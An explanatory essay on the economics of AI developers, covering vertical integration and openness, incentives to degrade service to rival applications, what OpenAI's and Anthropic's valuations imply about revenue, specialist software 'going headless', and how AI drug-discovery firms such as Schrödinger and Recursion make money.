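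The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a result. A customer who gives up on a complaint may look the same in the records as one who is satisfied. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief proposed payment for results in scientific work. A discovery may take years to earn anything, and the parties may disagree about how much the AI contributed.

### When a developer should own the application

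A model developer that owns an application doesn't have to charge the application a fee for using its model. But if the developer uses only its own model, it can't switch the application to a rival's even when that would be cheaper. Xu and colleagues compare this gain and loss in a two-period mathematical model.

In the first period, a developer sells access to its AI to an application company, which spends money adapting the AI to its product. The better the adaptation, the more people use the product. In the second period, a rival developer offers an equally capable AI for a low fee. The application company's experience makes the first developer's AI cheaper to adapt again. But documentation and tools that the first developer has published also make the rival's AI cheaper to adapt.

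For each unit of use, the application company earns θ and pays a fee of w. Adapting the AI well enough to attract Q units of use costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η measures how open the developer has been with its information and tools. The application company's profit is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c).

Xu and colleagues give an example in which θ is 5, c is 1 and η is 1.5 at full openness. The developer can charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5. If experience doesn't help much, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it charges 2.5 and is fully open. The application company then chooses Q = 2.5 × 2.5/2, or about 3.1. If one company owned both businesses and dropped the fee, it would choose a Q of 6.25. The fee has the same effect as the double markup in the taxi example.

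In the second period, the separate application company switches to the rival and pays a fee of 0.5. What the first developer published reduces the application company's adaptation costs by 60%. In the main version of the model, an integrated company can't switch. Its experience divides its costs by 1 + kQ, where Q is its use in the first period and k is the strength of learning. The formulas give the following results.

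| | Separate companies | Integrated, k = 0.05 | Integrated, k = 0.15 | Integrated, k = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in period 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Reduction in period 2 adaptation costs | 60%, from published knowledge | 24%, from experience | 48%, from experience | 53%, from experience |
| Use in period 2 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Joint profit of developer and application company | 43.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
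| Benefit to users | 103.8 | 53.2 | 92.9 | 107.7 |

Integration raises joint profit when k is above about 0.124, which means experience must reduce adaptation costs by at least 44%. Users benefit only when k is above about 0.172, which corresponds to a 52% reduction. Between those values, merging would raise the companies' joint profit but leave users worse off.

The losses come from the ban on switching, not from common ownership. If the integrated company could buy access to the rival's AI on the same terms, it would make 15.6 in the first period and 31.6 in the second. The total of 47.3 is more than the separate companies make together, however little the integrated company learns. Xu and colleagues also find that society is better off when an integrated company can use the rival for some of its work.

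Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, has kept that freedom. It added Anthropic's Claude to its office assistant in March 2026, according to Besanson.

If the two companies stay separate, the developer has to decide how much to publish. When learning is weak, it publishes everything and accepts that it will lose the customer. When k rises above about 0.19, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer still charges 2.5 but publishes much less to make switching harder, and η drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. When k is above about 0.24, it cuts its fee to 0.5 so that the customer will use the AI more and gain experience with it. It can then publish more without losing the customer, and η is back up to about 1.3 at a k of 0.25.

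If a law required full openness, a developer that knew it would lose the customer would therefore have no reason to offer the low fee. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if it leaves society worse off. In their example, that happens only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model allows. This range gives little reason to expect the trap often.

The model assumes that both AIs are equally capable and that the application company thinks only about its current profit. If one developer had a much better AI, customers would probably care more about that than about fees or experience. Nobody has established a typical value of k, although Xu and colleagues suggest measuring it by having teams with different amounts of experience adapt the same AI to new tasks, and then do the same with a rival's.

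### When worse service for rivals pays

Many application companies buy model access from a developer that competes with them. Programming tools such as Cursor and Replit build on Anthropic's API and compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. These companies have some of the same reasons to worry as a carmaker that buys software from Tesla.

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, because training is expensive and each additional use is cheap. They warned that a monopolist could then extend its power to applications. By April 2026, businesses could choose among three large API providers, so the market had not become a complete monopoly.

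Besanson examines how a provider could harm competing applications without raising the price of access. It could answer their requests more slowly, limit how much text the AI can handle at once or withhold features. The provider's own application would gain some of those competitors' customers, but the provider would lose access fees.

Suppose a competing application has a million customers, and the provider makes $40 a year from each through access fees. The provider slows the service, and 10% of the customers leave. Half of those move to the provider's own application, where it makes $100 a year from each. The provider gains $5 million a year there and loses $4 million in access fees, for a net gain of $1 million.

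But the competitor may notice and move its remaining 900,000 customers to another provider, which would cost the first provider $36 million a year. Slowing the service would then be profitable only if the chance of the competitor leaving was less than about 3%.

In Besanson's model, giving rivals worse service pays when:

αmS(1 − S + s) > pρη/q

The left side is what the provider's application gains from a wider gap in quality, and the right side is the access revenue that the wider gap puts at risk. On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI, m is the profit margin on the provider's own application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival remains this provider's customer, η is how strongly that chance depends on the quality of service (Xu and colleagues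 use η for openness), and q is the quality the rival receives.

A provider therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own application is very profitable, and less when access is expensive or rivals can leave easily. Besanson notes that software for moving work between AI models makes leaving easier. The formula assumes one provider, so it describes companies that depend heavily on a particular AI better than those that use several.

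Besanson uses this model to compare the largest companies and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to discriminate. Anthropic has little reason to discriminate to help its consumer chatbot, because that would endanger its much larger API business. It has more reason to do so in programming tools.

The numbers behind this ranking don't fit the model well. In the model, the gap in quality equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost factor that Besanson sets at 1. With the inputs for Google, an α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and 20 equal rivals, the left side can't exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share, but the paper reports a gap of about 0.27. The condition is still a useful guide to what a regulator should look for, but the ranking is closer to an informed judgement than a calculation. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence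 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than its rivals.

A provider could also wait until its rivals depend on its AI before worsening the service it sells them, a strategy Besanson calls "open early, closed late". If switching providers would cost a rival $5 million, the provider could worsen its service until the rival was losing almost that much, and the rival would still stay. An application company that foresaw this might avoid building on the provider's AI.

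Providers can also keep their best AI from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was especially good at cybersecurity. Companies without access couldn't build competing products on it. But criminals could misuse such a system, and Besanson accepts that a limited release can benefit society when the danger is real. To tell caution from self-interest, an outsider would need to know how the provider chose its partners and when it planned to admit others.

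### What would justify the valuations

OpenAI announced new funding in March 2026 that valued it at $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Anthropic's funding in May valued it at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Peterson asks whether these companies could be worth that much if they sold only access and subscriptions.

The method works backwards from the valuation to find the year-ten revenue that would make all the company's future free cash worth that much today. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, while the share of revenue left as free cash rises steadily from −10% to a mature level. After year ten, free cash grows by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 15%, a dollar received in ten years is worth 25 cents now, and at 10% it is worth 39 cents.

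| | 15% discount rate, 25% mature cash margin | 10% discount rate, 40% mature cash margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined revenue | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
| OpenAI's annual growth | 49% | 31% |
| Anthropic's annual growth | 41% | 23% |
| Combined share, if the world spends $5 trillion a year on AI software and services | 56% | 15% |

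In the 15% case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. The valuations therefore depend on both companies still being highly profitable in the late 2030s. Peterson also tests higher values that investors were discussing in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those values, the combined revenue the companies would need rises to $5.37 trillion in the 15% case and $1.41 trillion in the 10% case.

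Ordinary subscriptions would provide only a small part of this. In Peterson's example, 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business accounts bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. OpenAI would still have to earn about $295 billion from its API, even in the easier case.

AI model companies have begun to look for other income. OpenAI has tried advertising and taken a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate company, which it controls, to help customers deploy AI. Outside investors in that company are reportedly due a return of at least 17.5%, so OpenAI may have to give up much of the early profit.

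Services alone are unlikely to fill the gap. The consulting company Accenture generated $10.9 billion in free cash in its 2025 financial year. OpenAI would need about $330 billion a year in the 15% case, so a service business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of it.

A developer that takes on more of the work may keep a smaller share of its revenue after costs. If a customer spends $100 on a finished report, a developer that supplies only the AI might receive $30 and keep 40% of that, or $12. If the developer produces the whole report, it receives the full $100 and must keep more than 12% of it to earn more than $12.

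Peterson acknowledges that a valuation can't show which business investors had in mind. They may expect huge API sales or income from products that don't exist yet, or they may have paid too much. The study's main contribution is to show how much a business would have to earn to explain the price.

An AI developer may not get a share of the profit even when its model does useful work. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo carried out. The companies reported a 40% reduction in the cost of producing one protein. Ginkgo sells a product based on this work, but the companies haven't said whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales. As Teece would expect, Ginkgo is well placed to keep the profit because it has the laboratory and the customers.

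Customers may also replace the developer's AI with their own. The robot maker Figure wanted AI designed for its machines, while OpenAI had much broader aims, so Figure chose to develop its own AI. Peterson suggests that outside AI works well when the customer can define a task clearly, as Ginkgo did, and less well when the AI must keep changing with the customer's product. Tesla had a similar reason to stop relying on Mobileye.

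### Specialist companies behind a general agent

Companies that make AI products for fields such as accounting and law face a different decision. Their customers increasingly use general agents, which are AI systems that can plan a job and use other software to carry it out. An accountant might ask an agent to check invoices, and the agent might use one of these companies' products without the accountant opening it.

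Some founders and investors therefore advise specialists to "go headless", that is, to give up their own user interfaces and sell their expertise as a service that agents can use. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that this advice is good for some products and harmful for others.

A headless company is in much the same position as a robotaxi developer that finds all its passengers through Uber. The agent's provider has the relationship with the customer and decides which software the agent uses. It can see which requests are common and where the software fails, then build its own version or send the work to a competitor. Standard connections between agents and software make it easier for a headless company to offer its software to agents, but they also make the company easier to replace.

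Hydari and Muzaffar recommend looking at each task separately. Extracting figures from an invoice is easy to check, so a specialist can safely sell that as a component for other companies' agents. But an audit opinion requires someone to collect evidence, review it and sign. If a specialist lets an agent's provider take over those records and approvals, it may give away what customers were paying for.

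Many companies will need to do both. A legal software company could let any agent use its citation-checking tool but keep control of the process lawyers use to approve court filings. Hydari and Muzaffar say that such a company has two businesses. The citation tool needs to be fast, cheap and widely available, while customers of the approval system care more about records and trust.

Customers who rely on general agents may also build up what Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. Suppose a company's staff have written 40 sets of instructions telling agents to send any invoice above $10,000 to a manager. If the company lowers the limit to $5,000, someone has to find and change all 40, and agents using any set that was missed will keep applying the old limit. A specialist product that stores the rule in one place avoids this problem, which gives customers a reason to buy it even if a general agent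 can read invoices equally well.

This advantage may not last. Software has taken over much of the document review in large lawsuits, and automated advisers manage investments under the same legal duties as other registered advisers. Once customers and regulators accept a standard way to check the results, general agents can take on more of the work. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise specialists to work with several agent providers and keep direct relationships with customers. They argue from economic theory and examples, and don't measure how often companies that went headless have suffered.

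### Selling the software or developing the drug

A company with a good system for finding drugs faces a similar choice. It can sell the software to drug companies, work with them for a share of the proceeds, or develop its own drugs.

Schrödinger, an American company, mainly sells software that predicts how molecules will behave. Schrödinger (2025) reported $40.9 million of software revenue for the third quarter of 2025, with a gross margin of 73%. The resulting gross profit of about $30 million covered 40% of its operating expenses. The company also had $13.5 million of revenue from drug discovery, and it lost $32.8 million overall.

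Schrödinger has also tried the other options. In 2023, it was running early trials of two of its own drugs, and in 2024 it signed a research agreement with the Swiss drug company Novartis. Schrödinger (2024) said Novartis would pay $150 million upfront and up to $2.3 billion more if the work met certain milestones. Novartis also agreed to use much more of Schrödinger's software, so Schrödinger's software and drug research businesses may help each other find customers.

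Income from partners depends on the partners' plans. Schrödinger (2023) announced that another partner, Bristol Myers Squibb, had decided for strategic reasons not to continue with two cancer programmes. Schrödinger regained the rights to the programmes but lost the company that would have paid to develop them. Mobileye faced a similar risk when carmakers cancelled a model.

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, uses AI to find drugs and takes some of them through trials itself, which costs far more. The company had revenue of $5.2 million and lost $162.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TipRanks (2025). In August 2026, Recursion (2026) said it expected to spend less than $375 million in cash on operations that year.

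Recursion's most advanced evidence comes from REC-4881, a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes many bowel polyps and often leads to cancer. Patients in a mid-stage trial had 53% less polyp tissue after treatment, according to BriefGlance's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Reports Strong Clinical Progress and Cost Discipline*. The result is promising, but the company still needs a larger trial before it can seek approval.

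In November 2026, Recursion agreed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, on the design of that trial. Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, reports that the trial should start in the second half of 2027. The drug is therefore unlikely to bring in any sales revenue for several years.

Recursion also relies on partners to pay for its work. Recursion (2025) said it had received, or was about to receive, a total of more than $500 million from partners since its founding. That would cover about 16 months of spending at its 2026 rate. The total included $30 million from Roche and its subsidiary Genentech for a map of how genes affect a type of immune cell in the brain. This was a payment for results, because the companies paid when Recursion delivered the map, whether or not the map led to a drug.

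A company can make more on average by developing a drug itself than by licensing it, but it risks a large loss. Suppose a final trial costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of success, and an approved drug would be worth $500 million. A company that pays for the trial makes $150 million on average, but loses $100 million if the drug fails. If it instead licenses the drug for $30 million plus a fifth of the drug's value, it makes only $80 million on average but can't lose money on the trial. A company with $120 million might sensibly choose the licence, because a failed trial would leave it with only $20 million.

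The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026) reported in October that Recursion had raised $200 million and expected its cash to last into 2029. The money should be enough to start the large trial, but it may not last until the drug goes on sale.

Schrödinger is closer to supporting itself than Recursion is. Sanders (2026), in *Schrodinger (NASDAQ:SDGR) Issues Earnings Results*, reports revenue of $58.9 million and earnings of 8 cents a share for its latest quarter as of August 2026, when analysts had expected a loss. One good quarter doesn't prove that selling software is the better business, especially since Schrödinger also earns money from drug discovery. Schrödinger has the steadier income for now, but Recursion's investors are hoping for a successful drug, which could earn the company more than years of software sales.

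### Capital, liability and switching

A self-driving company can avoid buying cars by licensing its AI driver, but an AI developer that sells access still has to provide the computers. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had agreed to pay at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade. It would owe about 80% of this even if it didn't use the computers, and many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. Like a taxi operator with a large fleet, Anthropic therefore has to pay for capacity whether or not customers use it.

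Computers are more flexible than taxis, though, because they can process an API customer's request one minute and run the developer's own application the next. A developer that already sells access can therefore launch an application without buying the equivalent of a new fleet. Spending on drug development is the least flexible of the three. An operator can move its taxis to another city if demand is weak, but a drug company can't recover the money it spent on a failed trial.

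Companies that sell access to their models also share some revenue with intermediaries, much as robotaxi companies do with Uber. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16% of the revenue from those sales. The cloud companies also sell computing power to Anthropic and may offer competing AI models.

Liability for AI work is similar to liability under the levels of driving automation. An accountant who checks an AI's draft before signing it is like a driver supervising a Level 2 system. The AI can still be useful if it makes mistakes, as long as the accountant catches them. A company that sells a finished audit must get the work right without the customer's supervision and answer for any errors, as a robotaxi operator does.

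An accountant usually has more time to catch an AI's mistake than a driver, who may have only seconds to react. A reader can correct a bad draft before it harms anyone, but no one gets that chance when an AI agent sends a payment or changes a working computer system by itself. Drugs are different because regulators require evidence from trials before a company can sell them.

Customers can also switch AI models more easily than carmakers can switch driving software. A carmaker may need years to test a new supplier's system in a particular car, while many application companies already connect to several AI providers. Microsoft could offer Claude alongside OpenAI's models without replacing customers' computers. An AI provider that treats its customers badly is therefore likely to lose them sooner than a car supplier would, unless those customers have spent years adapting their products to its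 AI.
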